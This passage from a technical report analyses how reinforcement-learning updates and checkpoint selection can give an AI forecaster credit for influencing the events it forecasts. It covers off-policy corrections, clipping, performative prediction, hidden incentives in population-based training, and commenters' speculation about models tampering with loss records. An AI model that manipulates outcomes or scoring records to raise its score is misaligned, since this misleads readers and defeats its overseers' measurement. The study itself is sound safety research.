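Clipping makes the total update larger but removes four fifths of its response to influence. The difference between the updates with and without influence falls from 0.0288 to 0.0058. If the forecasts have no effect, the clipped update is still +0.0144, although 0.9 is then a bad forecast and the exact update is negative, so clipping has also added a pull towards the forecasts the issuing version tended to make.

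The direction of the bias from clipping depends on how the model has drifted. Suppose the issuing version forecast 0.9 a tenth of the time and the updated version does so half the time. With self-fulfilling forecasts, the exact gradient is +0.04, but clipping drops the successful 0.9 forecasts and keeps the failed ones, which gives −0.0144. A developer therefore cannot conclude from the sign of a clipped update whether influence was rewarded.

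All this requires the program to measure w from the version that issued the forecast. By default, verl measures it from the current model, so ratios start at 1 and drift that built up while the question was open does not affect clipping.

#### Clipping fewer tokens

Clipping reduces accuracy when data are old. In *Prosperity Before Collapse*, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) trained models on responses at least 256 updates old. Without clipping, the models at first learned much faster, sometimes as fast as on fresh data, but later collapsed. An analysis of 90 million tokens showed that the ratio moved furthest from 1 where the model had been least certain what to write. The digits of a forecast are probably such tokens, so clipping may affect them more often than the surrounding prose.

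M2PO filters only tokens that PPO might clip: those with positive advantage and a ratio above 1, or negative advantage and a ratio below 1. It removes the tokens with the largest squared log-ratios until the average over the rest is at most 0.04. On the largest model, this cut the share of removed tokens from 1.22% to 0.06%.

| Average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks | GRPO, lag 0–3 | GRPO, lag 256–259 | M2PO, lag 256–259 |
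|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 25.2% | 22.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | 52.6% |

When Huang and colleagues reproduced M2PO at a lag of 12, training collapsed. They suspect that the mixture of ages in their data caused this, since Zheng, Zhao and Chen had more success with data of nearly uniform age. They also ran the test on hardware that enlarges the mismatch between sampling and training. A forecaster's questions resolve after different delays, so its data would also have mixed ages.

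In the two-forecast example, a failed forecast of 0.9 has a squared log-ratio of 2.6. On its own, this is far over M2PO's limit, and M2PO gives the same result as PPO clipping. But the limit applies to the average over the tokens examined. If failed forecasts make up less than about 1 in 65 of those tokens and the other ratios are near 1, M2PO keeps the failed forecasts and the full influence credit. The credit is therefore more likely to survive when a short forecast comes with long reasoning.

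*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces collapse on old data to bad tokens with low ratios, a class that includes the failed forecasts of 0.9. Widening the clipping interval from [0.8, 1.2] to [0, 5] restored strong early learning. It would also restore the exact +0.0144 in the example, because both weights fall inside the wider interval. PPO therefore removes some tokens that carry correct credit along with some that destabilize training, and the two kinds can't be distinguished by their ratios alone.

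#### Tighter clipping where drift is large

SAT (Staleness-Adaptive Trust Region), by Yang and colleagues, instead narrows the clipping range for the tokens with the largest log-ratios. It finds the log-ratio size q that 90% of the tokens in a batch do not exceed. For a token whose log-ratio size d is above q, it multiplies the clipping width by 1/(1 + (d/q)²) on the side where the ratio has already moved. With the usual width of 0.2, a token just beyond q gets a width of about 0.1, and one at 3q gets 0.02.

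The scores below are for each run's best checkpoint on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. SAT combined with whole-response clipping and the software correction scored 35.83% at lag 1 and 34.79% at lag 8. The same combination without SAT scored 34.00% and 33.13%, so SAT added less than two points at each lag. Plain GRPO scored 31.25% and 30.17%, and its lag-8 run later collapsed.

SAT changes nothing for the weights 1.8 and 0.2, because PPO already clips the outward updates, but it matters when the gap between versions is small. If the updated version forecasts 0.9 in 45% of cases instead of 50%, the weights are 1.1 and 0.9, and PPO clips neither. The gradient is +0.040 if forecasts are self-fulfilling and −0.040 if they have no effect on the outcome. If q is 0.05 and these tokens lie beyond it, SAT clips the outward updates, and the gradients become +0.055 and +0.040 respectively.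 The pull towards the issuing version then appears after a shift of only five percentage points.

### Caps and masks

A cap c replaces the weight w with min(w, c). In the example, a cap of 1 reduces the weight of the 0.5 forecast from 1.8 to 1 and leaves the other weight at 0.2. The update shrinks by 22% in both columns of the table and keeps its sign.

A cap weakens the credit for forecasts that the updated version makes more often than its predecessor did. If the versions swap roles, the influential forecast of 0.9 has a weight of 5. Capping that weight at 1 reduces the gradient from +0.04 to +0.0112. A model that has recently learned to make influential forecasts would get too little credit for the few its predecessor made.

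Huang and colleagues compared caps and masks at thresholds of 2 and 8, at a lag of 12. Capping the weight of the whole response at 8 delayed collapse longest but did not prevent it. For the 2,000-token responses above, about 2% of the weights would exceed 8, but those responses account for 57% of the total weight. The cap raises the effective sample size from 0.7% to 14% and lowers the average weight from 1 to 0.59. If scores are unrelated to weights, 59% of the credit remains, and credit for accuracy and credit for influence fall by the same proportion. The AdamW optimizer, used in most of these experiments, rescales gradients by their recent size, which partly undoes a uniform reduction.

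A mask entirely drops any sample outside its interval. With the interval from 0.5 to 1.5, it drops both forecasts in the example, so no credit reaches the updated version. Whole-response masks at either threshold also discarded nearly all of Huang and colleagues' data.

Hu and colleagues avoid that with a mask that drops a response if its average drift per token exceeds a threshold, which was between 0.001 and 0.01 in their experiments. One version rejected only 0.13% of responses. At lag 4, a small model reached 33.7% on two years of AIME problems with the mask and 30.6% without it. Applying the same threshold to single tokens made training collapse by step 1,237, because a dropped token remains in the context of every later token.

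Either forecast in the example has a drift of 0.51 by this measure, so it would fail the test if it were a one-token response. But when it comes at the end of 2,000 tokens that have not drifted, it adds only 0.0003 to the average, so it passes and keeps all its credit.

#### Scaling a whole group

He, Jin and colleagues (2026) show in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* that exact weights remain correct on average if the delay does not affect which samples come back. The delay then does harm through noise, which forces developers to limit the weights, and through the bias those limits introduce. In the paper's bound, the bias term grows with the fourth power of the delay at a fixed step size, so doubling the delay multiplies that term by 16.

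Their remedy multiplies all the weights in a group by the same factor, min(1, (1 + ε)/w̄), where w̄ is the group's average weight. This can shorten the group's update but doesn't change its direction. In a large group, w̄ is close to 1 and the factor rarely has much effect, so the two-forecast example would keep almost all of its +0.0144.

With a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a fixed lag of 128, their method solved 59.0% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 55.4% for dropping each overweighted response separately and 35.3% for ordinary GRPO. In simulations where longer responses arrived later, with average lags of 140 to 160, their method also had the highest average accuracy over repeated samples at all three model sizes.

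Clipping, weight caps and age limits don't correct the baseline, which may also be out of date. *BRACE* (2026) addresses that separate problem, as does COPC, which *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* mentions.

### Smaller steps instead of smaller weights

Huang and colleagues keep the cap of 8 and also scale the learning rate. Their method, VCPO, takes the effective sample size as a share of the batch, divides it by its value on fresh data, and multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the result. In the example that factor is √0.61 = 0.78, which turns +0.0144 into +0.0112. The cap at 1 gives the same figure by coincidence. A smaller step reduces credit for accuracy and credit for influence in the same proportion, so it slows learning without changing what the model learns to prefer.

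VCPO also uses the baseline that minimizes noise. This baseline is an average of the scores, with each sample weighted by w² times the squared size of its gradient. In the self-fulfilling case the baseline is −0.17, the same as the mean score.

| Task, 7-billion-parameter model | Lag | Synchronous accuracy | VCPO accuracy | GPU hours, synchronous and VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143 and 90 |
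| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134 and 93 |
| AIME 2025 with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420 and 169 |

Training remained stable up to a lag of 128. A fixed learning rate ten times lower also improved stability, but the model learned more slowly and was less accurate at the end of training. He and colleagues found that VCPO performed worse than their own method at average lags near 140, scoring 43.6% compared with 59.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

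For 2,000-token responses with an effective sample size of 0.7%, the step size factor is 0.08. This factor and the cap together would let about 5% of the credit reach the updated version in each update. The loss is smaller if the reasoning is short, and a developer wanting to preserve the credit could run more updates.

### Age limits

The simplest rule discards data above a certain age. Li and colleagues describe two systems that limit lag by scheduling. AReaL restricts how far generation may run ahead of training. DORA keeps a fixed-size window of model versions and moves it forward only when every response from the oldest version has arrived. If DORA also had to wait for each forecast to resolve, a single year-long question could hold up the window for a year.

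Most of the lags tested are short by the standards of forecasting. At 28 seconds per update, 256 updates take two hours, and the longest fixed delay that He and colleagues tested, 512 updates, takes four hours. An age limit of 512 updates would exclude every next-day question in a system that trains continuously at that speed. FutureWorld, which makes roughly 10 to 40 updates a day, would take about a week to reach 256 updates at the faster rate and nearly a month at the slower one.

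An age limit keeps all the credit for forecasts that resolve within it and discards the rest. For forecasts that resolve later, the updated version is trained on neither the outcome nor the value of its predecessor's influence. He et al. reject age limits for language models because they favour short responses, which finish sooner. Dropping late gradients similarly favours questions that resolve quickly.

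Age limits can also affect which outcomes enter training. For example, a system that discards forecasts after seven days might ask whether a bank run will happen within 30 days. If a run happens on day 3, the question resolves as "yes" and the forecast enters training. If no run happens, the question resolves on day 30, after the forecast has been discarded. Every outcome that enters training is therefore a "yes", so even plain outcome fitting would push the forecast towards 1. A policy gradient would be computed only from forecasts that were followed by an early run. The result of He et al. does not cover this case, because the outcome determines which samples come back. A developer can avoid the problem by holding every forecast until the question's deadline, even if the answer is known earlier, and applying the same age limit to all questions with that deadline.

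## What importance weights cannot correct

Even without clipping or caps, importance weights transfer the right credit only under five conditions. Readers must respond to a forecast the same way whichever version made it, and the issuing version must have been able to make every forecast in question. Readers must not have changed since the forecast, later forecasts must not have shaped the result, and the outcomes that reach training must be representative. An ordinary forecasting system can break any of these conditions. The forecasting examples below are original calculations.

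### Readers who respond to a version's average

A site's readers may react to its reputation more than to any single forecast. Suppose the site forecasts many similar events, and each happens with probability 0.2 + 0.5m, where m is the average forecast of the model version in use. The issuing version averages 0.8, so every logged outcome has probability 0.6, whether the forecast was 0.7 or 0.9. Changing how much each forecast counts through importance weights does not change that probability.

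If the updated version's forecasts lie close to 0.3, its weighted policy gradient averages 2(0.6 − 0.3) = +0.6. This is the same gradient as fitting the outcome would give, and it includes the inherited shift but no credit for influencing the outcome.

Removing the version gap would not restore the credit for influence. If the updated version published its own forecasts, every event would have probability 0.35, and the policy gradient would be +0.1, which is the accuracy term alone. Influence contributes to a policy gradient only when the probability of an event varies with the forecast, and here it is the same after every forecast.

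In practice, readers probably respond to both the forecast and the reputation. The table splits the same total response between the two, again with p_old = 0.8 and p_new = 0.3.

| Share of the response that depends on the average | Accuracy term | Inherited shift | Influence credit | Weighted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.1 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Half | +0.1 | +0.25 | −0.1 | +0.25 |
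| All | +0.1 | +0.5 | 0 | +0.6 |

The remaining credit is proportional to the part of the response that depends on the individual forecast. The rest of the response produces an inherited shift.

#### Performative reinforcement learning

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* gives a general model of influence through overall behaviour, in which both the rewards and the transitions between states depend on the whole policy in use. As with forecasts, a stable policy is the best response to the environment it creates, while an optimal policy gets the most reward once its effect on that environment is counted.

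An example from the paper has two actions, a and b. If the policy chooses a with probability θ, action a earns 1/2 − εθ and action b earns 1/2 + εθ, where ε is a small positive number. Action b never earns less than a, so always choosing b is stable. That policy earns 1/2, but choosing a with probability 1/4 earns 1/2 + ε/8 on average, because it raises the reward for b.

An ordinary policy gradient misses this because it treats the two rewards as fixed. It follows the slope −2εθ, which leads to θ = 0, but the true slope is ε(1 − 4θ). At θ = 0.1, the policy gradient is −0.2ε and the true slope is +0.6ε. With importance-weighted data from an older version, the policy gradient becomes −2εθ_old, which is no closer to the true slope.

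The paper's main theorem concerns repeated retraining, in which each new policy is the best response to the environment its predecessor created. Retraining converges to a stable policy if the objective includes a penalty with weight above

12S^(3/2)(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

Here S is the number of possible situations, γ is the discount on future rewards, and ε_r and ε_p measure how strongly the rewards and the transitions respond to the policy. With ten situations, γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.01 and ε_p = 0, the weight has to exceed about 76,000, while the total reward is at most 10 if no single reward exceeds 1. The penalty would then dominate the objective, so the theorem gives little information about realistic training.

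A stable policy receives no credit for its influence on the environment. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presented the first polynomial-time method that reaches the optimal policy instead, provided the penalty is strong enough relative to the environment's response. The method estimates the full gradient by comparing the values of slightly different policies, each in the environment it creates.

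For a forecaster, that means publishing forecasts from two versions and waiting for both sets of outcomes. Suppose the versions have separate readers and their forecasts average 0.3 and 0.32. If events happen with probability 0.2 + 0.5m, where m is a version's average forecast, the expected scores are −0.230 and −0.232. Each version would need about 64,000 resolved questions for the expected difference to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. At FutureWorld's rate of about 320 questions a day, collecting both sets would take about 400 days.

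#### Influence that builds up slowly

A model version's reputation also persists after the version is replaced. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) describes a population whose next state depends on both its current state and the new model. In one example, groups learn about a new model at different speeds, so some still react to models that the institution has already replaced. In another, the population moves a fixed fraction of the way towards its full response in each round.

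Apply the second example to a question that recurs every week, with a fraction of 0.1:

q_t = 0.9q_{t−1} + 0.1(0.2 + 0.5p_t).

In the long run, the event's probability q still responds to the forecast with slope 0.5. But this week's probability responds to this week's forecast with a slope of only 0.05, and the remaining 0.45 is spread over later weeks. A training program that scores each forecast only on its own outcome would transfer a tenth of the influence credit, even with exact importance weights.

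Brown and colleagues looked for a stable pair, in which the model is the best fit to the population and the population no longer changes under that model. They proved that retraining every round converges to such a pair under suitable conditions, which are stricter when the population has memory. In one example, the next outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the last outcome and θ is the prediction. Each change in the prediction is 2ε times the previous one, so retraining converges only if ε is below 1/2, compared with below 1 without the memory term εd.

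They also studied a slower strategy that keeps each model in place until the population has nearly settled. It can need fewer retrainings, but its guaranteed upper limit on total rounds is higher.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou et al., 2024) extended this work to reinforcement learning. Its method deploys the same policy several times, then retrains on samples from more than one of those rounds. In simulations, this converged significantly faster than retraining on the latest round alone. The paper's formula implies that pooling rounds reduces the samples needed per deployment by a fraction smaller than ε, which here measures how strongly the environment depends on its previous state, so old rounds help most where the environment responds slowly. But repeating one policy cannot show what a different policy would have caused,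 and this method also aims for a stable policy.

A slow response to forecasts can also create an incentive to influence the outcome when a single score would not. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) analyses yes-or-no outcomes with squared error. In its "rapid deployment" case, the forecaster is scored on people who are still reacting to the previous forecast. If there is only one round, the best forecast is the accurate one.

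With two rounds, the first forecast can make the second event more predictable. Suppose the first event has a probability of 60%, and the second event's probability is the average of 60% and the first forecast. If the second score counts 0.9 times as much as the first, their formula gives 65.8% as the best first forecast. This raises the second event's probability to 62.9%, which the second forecast reports accurately. Only the second score rewards the exaggeration in the first forecast, so a program that scores each forecast separately would not reinforce it.

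### Readers who have changed since the forecast

Importance weights compare two versions of the model, so they cannot correct for changes in the readers, who may have learned to trust the forecasts less since the old one was published. Suppose the old response to a forecast p was f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, and the updated version forecasts 0.3. The table shows the gradient that version should receive under three possible current responses, each with a fixed point at 0.4.

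| Readers today | Response | Accuracy term | Influence credit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond as before | 0.2 + 0.5p | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Mostly ignore forecasts | 0.36 + 0.1p | +0.18 | −0.04 | +0.14 |
| Act against forecasts | 0.6 − 0.5p | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

The weighted gradient from the old data is −0.1 in every case. If readers now mostly ignore the forecasts, this gradient lowers a forecast that should rise.

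In principle, a second weight could correct this. It would be the outcome's probability under today's response divided by its probability under the old one. For a forecast of 0.3 and readers who mostly ignore it, the weight would be 0.39/0.35 = 1.11 if the event happened and 0.61/0.65 = 0.94 if it did not. But the trainer needs to know today's response, and learning it takes new forecasts that have resolved.

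Many questions never recur. Once an election is over, a forecast can no longer influence it, so the credit matters only through its effect on other questions. To a first approximation, an update that changes the forecast on question A changes the forecast on question B in proportion to the overlap of their gradients, ∇p_A · ∇p_B. This product contains no term for whether B's readers react. Credit for influencing a bank run could therefore push a forecast of the temperature in Dallas away from the truth, if the model represents the two questions similarly. The credit could instead generalize more selectively, to questions with attentive readers, and the update formulas don't determine which will happen.

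### Forecasts that later versions revised

A site may revise its forecast every week until the question resolves. The outcome then reflects both the first forecast and everything later versions published. An importance weight for the first forecast alone does not correct for the influence of those later versions.

Suppose the first forecast is 0.5 or 0.9, a later version may revise it once, and the event then happens with the probability the final forecast gave. The system scores the final forecast. In the logged data, earlier versions always kept the first forecast, so the expected score was −0.09 when starting at 0.9 and −0.25 when starting at 0.5, a difference of 0.16. The updated version would revise a first forecast of 0.9 down to 0.5 half the time, which lowers the expected score of starting at 0.9 to −0.17. The true advantage of starting at 0.9 is then 0.08, half the difference in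 the logged data.

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this error *advantage staleness* in *COPC*. They studied it within single responses, where the old version wrote the tokens that follow the one being trained. A standard critic, a second model that predicts the final score from an unfinished response, learns how well the old version would have continued. COPC corrects this by weighting each change in the critic's prediction by the ratio of the two versions' token probabilities, clipped on both sides. A separate mask drops tokens whose ratio is too far from 1.

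Clipping the ratios makes the correction partial. Hu, Zhou and colleagues proved that the critic then learns the value of an intermediate policy, whose probabilities are proportional to the old policy's probabilities multiplied by the clipped ratios. In the two-forecast example, the old version forecasts 0.9 in 50% of cases and the new version in 10%. If the ratios are clipped to between 0.8 and 1.2, the critic learns the value of a version that forecasts 0.9 in 40% of cases.

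| Average accuracy | Best rival asynchronous method | COPC without the critic correction | COPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with tools, 4B model | 48.26% | 48.11% | 50.29% |
| Search questions, 3B model | 41.80% | 40.80% | 44.57% |

The middle column isolates the effect of the correction, which adds two to four points. Training on the mathematics task stayed stable at lags from 8 to 64 updates. The best correction strength depended on the mask. Weakening the correction improved accuracy with a strict mask but reduced it with a loose one.

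In *BRACE*, the gap between the two versions' expected scores was largest near the start of a response and shrank towards the end, because an early token has more of the old version's text after it. For the same reason, the first forecast in a series would probably be affected most.

Correcting the whole remainder of a response is difficult. If each ratio is capped at 1, the product shrinks exponentially with length and the final reward almost disappears from the critic's target. If the correction stops early and uses the critic's prediction for the rest, the reward does not enter the target directly. BRACE accumulates the ratios over only the next 100 tokens and then uses the recorded final reward with a constant weight. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research with a search tool, it scored 0.269, against 0.245 for the best alternative. Accuracy still declined with lag. In one series of runs,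 the score was 0.39 at a lag of 5, 0.35 at 10, and between 0.29 and 0.31 at lags from 15 to 50.

Both experiments concern a single response with one reward at the end, and no reader could react partway through. A 100-token window would also end long before a revision made the following week. If BRACE were applied to a series of forecasts, it would correct for the reasoning immediately after each token but leave in place the effect of almost everything that predecessors published later.

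### Forecasts the old version could not make

A forecast missing from the old data can also distort the credit for the others. Suppose in the two-forecast example that the issuing version always forecast 0.5, while the updated version forecasts 0.9 a tenth of the time. The weight on 0.5 is 0.9, and the average update is

0.9 × (−0.25) × (−0.1) = +0.0225.

The result is the same whether forecasts of 0.9 come true or have no effect on the event, although the correct values are +0.0144 in the first case and −0.0144 in the second. Training makes 0.9 more likely only because every logged forecast of 0.5 has a negative score. Subtracting the old version's mean score of −0.25 makes the update zero, which removes the false push toward 0.9 but still provides no information about that forecast.

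COPC's proof assumes that the old version gives some probability to every token the new one might generate, and *Performative Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar assumption when data are limited. Sampling settings that exclude unlikely tokens can break this assumption even if the model itself gives those tokens a small probability.

BRACE needs the probability the old version gave each token when it sampled it. If nobody stored these probabilities or kept the old weights to recompute them, the trainer has to use a substitute. According to *BRACE*, PPO-EWMA replaces the unavailable version with a running average of the model's parameters.

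A substitute can distort the credit considerably. If the issuing version gave a forecast of 0.9 half the time but the substitute does so only 30% of the time, the weights become 1.29 and 0.33 instead of 1.8 and 0.2. The update is then +0.003 if forecasts are self-fulfilling and −0.045 if they have no effect. The difference measures the response to influence and is two thirds larger than it should be.

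### Outcomes that arrive late

As with age limits, training only on the outcomes that are known early gives a biased picture. Online advertisers have studied this problem for years when predicting whether someone who clicks on an ad will later buy something, called a conversion. In one public data set from the advertising company Criteo, half of the conversions came more than a day after the click and 13% came more than two weeks after.

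*A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui, Morishita and colleagues, 2020) treats missing conversions as a mismatch between observed and final labels. A model that counts every click without a conversion as a "no" will forecast too low. The paper corrects this with an importance weight that compares final labels with observed ones and does not account for model versions. If a fraction s of the eventual conversions has arrived, each observed "yes" gets the weight 1/s, and each observed "no" gets a weight equal to the probability that it is a true "no".

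If an event has probability 0.35 and half of its occurrences are already known, the observed frequency is 0.175. Weighting "yes" by 2 and "no" by 0.65/0.825 = 0.79 restores the frequency to 0.35. To estimate s, Yasui and colleagues pretended that training had taken place some days earlier and checked which conversions would have been missing on that date.

*Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues at Twitter, 2019) labeled every advertisement "no" immediately and added a second copy labeled "yes" if the user clicked. This made the observed click frequency p/(1 + p) instead of p, which the paper corrected with weights computed from the model's own prediction, without passing gradients through the weights. *Real Negatives Matter* (Gu, Sheng and colleagues at Alibaba, 2021) also added a second copy of each confirmed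 "no", because duplicating only the "yes" cases changes which kinds of users appear in the data.

| Live test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yasui and colleagues | The same model without weights | 31% more conversions at 28% higher cost |
| Ktena and colleagues | Training on uncorrected labels | 55% more revenue per thousand requests |
| Gu and colleagues | A model not updated on new data | 8.5% higher conversion rate |

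These are business results, and they overstate the gain in accuracy. The weighted model in the first test made higher predictions and therefore higher bids, and its cost per conversion fell by only 2%, which was not statistically significant. The 8.5% also includes the benefit of training on fresh data. Gu and colleagues' test on the Criteo data gives a cleaner measure. Their method achieved 97% as much improvement in log-likelihood as a model with immediate access to the final labels. *TWICE* (2026) addresses conversions that take especially long, and *MTL-MHOL* (2026) still uses the weights of Yasui and colleagues as a benchmark.

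A forecaster would need both kinds of weight, one for the version gap and one for late outcomes, and the second would have to depend on the published forecast. Suppose a bank run has probability 0.35 whatever the site publishes, but a higher forecast makes it happen sooner. After a forecast of 0.4, 80% of the eventual runs have happened by the training date, but after a forecast of 0.3, only 40% have. The observed frequencies are therefore 0.28 and 0.14, and a policy gradient based on them would wrongly include credit for influencing whether the run happens. Weights of 1/0.8 and 1/0.4 restore 0.35 in both cases. A common weight of 1/0.6 gives 0.47 and 0.23, so the false influence remains.

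Advertisers can estimate such delays from millions of clicks, most of which receive a final label within weeks. A forecaster has far fewer questions, and some never receive a label. FutureWorld drops questions whose answers it cannot retrieve. If the outcome or the published forecast affects whether an answer can be found, the remaining questions are a biased sample, and the dropped questions will never receive the labels needed to estimate the weights.

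## When versions are selected by their resolved scores

A developer can also assign credit by comparing whole versions and keeping the checkpoint, learning rate or training recipe with the best score. This selection can reward influence on outcomes even if every training update only fits forecasts to the outcomes that occurred.

Hardt's penalized refitting gives an example. In the running example, f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, a penalty of 0.5 moved the final forecast from the accurate 0.4 to 0.2. The lower forecast is wrong by 0.1, yet by this report's calculation it scores −0.22 on average, against −0.24 for the accurate one. A developer who tried both settings on live questions would probably keep the penalty, and a larger penalty would score even better. Each run's forecasts helped to produce the outcomes on which the developer scores it, so the comparison between the runs contains influence credit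 even though no update within either run does.

### Two small tests

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike ran the founding experiments on this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that a learning algorithm causes in its own future data. They describe an incentive to cause such a shift as "hidden" if the shift would improve the algorithm's score but the algorithm does not learn to cause it. Adding an outer loop can reveal a hidden incentive, even though the scoring method stays the same.

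In their prediction test, a learner predicts two random numbers and is scored by squared error. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the prediction for the second number exceeds 0.5, the first number stops varying at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected loss at the current step and removes the first number's entire variance from the expected loss at the next step.

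The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. The researchers trained the learner with a policy gradient that ignored all future rewards, so they wanted it to defect. A learner that mostly cooperates fails the test, because it gives up current reward to improve its situation in the next round.

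The outer loop used population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel. After a fixed number of updates, called the interval, it ranks the learners and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It copies both the parameters and settings such as the learning rate, then randomly changes the settings. In these tests, it ranked the learners only by their performance on the last step of each interval.

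Plain learners almost always passed both tests. Learners under population-based training often failed, especially with short intervals and large populations. Krueger and colleagues had expected both effects. Short intervals give selection more chances to act, and a large population is more likely to include an outlier that does well by cooperating, which selection then copies.

A rough calculation, original to this report, shows how the interval between rounds of selection could affect forecasts. It assumes that each update closes a tenth of the distance to the accurate forecast of 0.4, and that each round of selection lowers the forecast by 0.01 because lower forecasts score better. If selection follows every update, the forecast settles at 0.30. If it follows every tenth update, the forecast settles at about 0.385, because more updates correct each reduction before the next one.

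### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, rotates N learners through N separate copies of the environment. Each learner acts once in a copy and then moves to the next. If N is larger than the number of steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round.

A learner that cooperates still takes the loss, but the benefit goes to the learner that enters the copy next, which raises a rival's score and lowers the cooperator's rank. Context swapping made learners in both tests behave much like plain learners. Malenfant and Richards (2026), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, study a similar situation in which one agent benefits from another's unobserved action. They treat the difficulty of assigning credit as an obstacle to cooperation, whereas context swapping creates it on purpose.

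The remedy was weaker with 10 learners and an interval of 1, and the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Cooperation at an interval of 1 is puzzling even without swapping, because selection is then based on a single reward and cannot be measuring performance over a longer period. Krueger and colleagues attribute it to a correlation between rounds, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too and so tends to be in a better situation.

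In their example, five learners all cooperate and earn 0. One of them, A, switches to defection and earns +1/2, so selection replaces another learner, B, with a copy of A. In the next round, B defects for the first time and earns +1/2, while A defects against its own earlier defection and earns −1/2. Selection then replaces A with a copy of B, and the cycle repeats. Defection never takes over because each defector's earlier defection soon lowers its score.

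Two further experiments separated this correlation from selection over longer periods. In the first, the outer loop was itself a policy gradient on the summed reward of the interval, and learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than 1. The second had no outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action and usually takes the better one. The learners gave no weight to future rewards and chose at random 10% of the time. Ten of 30 nevertheless cooperated most of the time, and this persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

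A learner that tends to repeat itself mostly gets 0 for cooperating and −1/2 for defecting, which can hide the immediate gain from defecting. The Q-learning result depended on initializing the learners with one artificial memory of a bad defection and a first round that followed cooperation. Without this kind of initialization, the learners always defected. Context swapping prevented mostly cooperative behaviour in every Q-learning run.

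#### Where swapping failed

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased that user type's interest in the topic, and users visited more often if they liked what they saw. The recommender learned to predict clicks. In 20 trials with 20 learners each, the outer loop selected among them by accuracy every ten steps.

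Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made the users' interests and the mix of user types change faster. Selected recommenders caused more change than equally accurate unselected ones when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. The researchers built the users' responses into the simulation, so it shows that selection can amplify such changes but not how large they are on a real news site.

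Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes when combined with selection, and it slowed learning without selection. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable here because the user populations diverge, so the best behaviour in one copy may be wrong in another. A developer who rotated forecasters between news sites would have the same problem if each site's readers responded differently from the others'.

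### Who shares the benefit

Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) gives a conceptual argument, covering supervised learning, for why plain learners usually pass. Suppose a network could make a later question much easier by answering an earlier one slightly worse. The gradient on the earlier question penalizes the worse answer. The gradient on the later question strengthens the parts of the network that produced the easy answer, whether or not those parts made the question easy. Parts that benefit from the manipulation without being penalized for it, which Demski calls parasites, can therefore displace the part that manipulates. The argument fails if the same parts both manipulate and answer the later question.

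Context swapping puts rival learners in the position of these parasites. Selecting whole versions has the opposite effect, because all the parts of a version share its score. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski describes an old disagreement about systems that learn sets of rules. "Michigan-style" systems gave credit to individual rules, while "Pittsburgh-style" systems evolved whole sets, keeping or discarding each set as a unit. Keeping the best checkpoint is a Pittsburgh-style method, so a part that manipulates readers survives if the version containing it scores well, whichever part used the manipulation.

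The same post argues that prediction provides gradients "for free", since the outcome shows which way the forecast should move. Learning to act is harder because the learner does not see what reward other actions would have brought. Evolution avoids this problem because reproductive success determines which genomes spread. Selection by live scores similarly keeps the versions that score well, whatever the reason, so it cannot separate accuracy from influence.

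A commenter on *Partial Agency* argued that evolutionary algorithms would by default favour models that make their own later tasks easier, but then withdrew the argument. If every member of a population faces the same later questions, making them easier helps all members and gives the manipulator no advantage. Krueger and colleagues' learners each had a separate environment, so a cooperator kept the benefit of its own past cooperation unless the environments were swapped. The result of selection therefore depends on whether the competing versions share outcomes.

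Other commenters questioned how much Demski's argument rules out. One suggested that a model trained on many different questions might adopt low recorded loss as a goal, and then tamper with the record of the current question. Demski agreed that learning from one question at a time does not rule this out, though another commenter thought a model was unlikely to acquire such a complicated goal. Models that plan across questions might also be simpler, and so easier to find in training. Demski replied that they would still lose out eventually if training penalized manipulation, but conceded that they might appear in practice.

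Another gap arises when several forecasts would each come true if made. According to *IID vs Myopia*, Demski's formal account of short-sighted objectives does not rule out manipulation through the choice between such self-fulfilling prophecies. In the bank-run example, selecting versions by live Brier score can favour one that forecasts a run with certainty, because that forecast has the best expected score.

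### Three ways to credit a late score

If the version has changed by the time a question resolves, the developer has to decide which version or recipe to credit with the score. The table gives an original calculation of how the credited score changes with a candidate's forecast, for candidates that forecast close to 0.3 and with f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. A negative total means that selection favours lower forecasts, even though the accurate forecast is 0.4.

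| What receives the credit | Accuracy term | Influence credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
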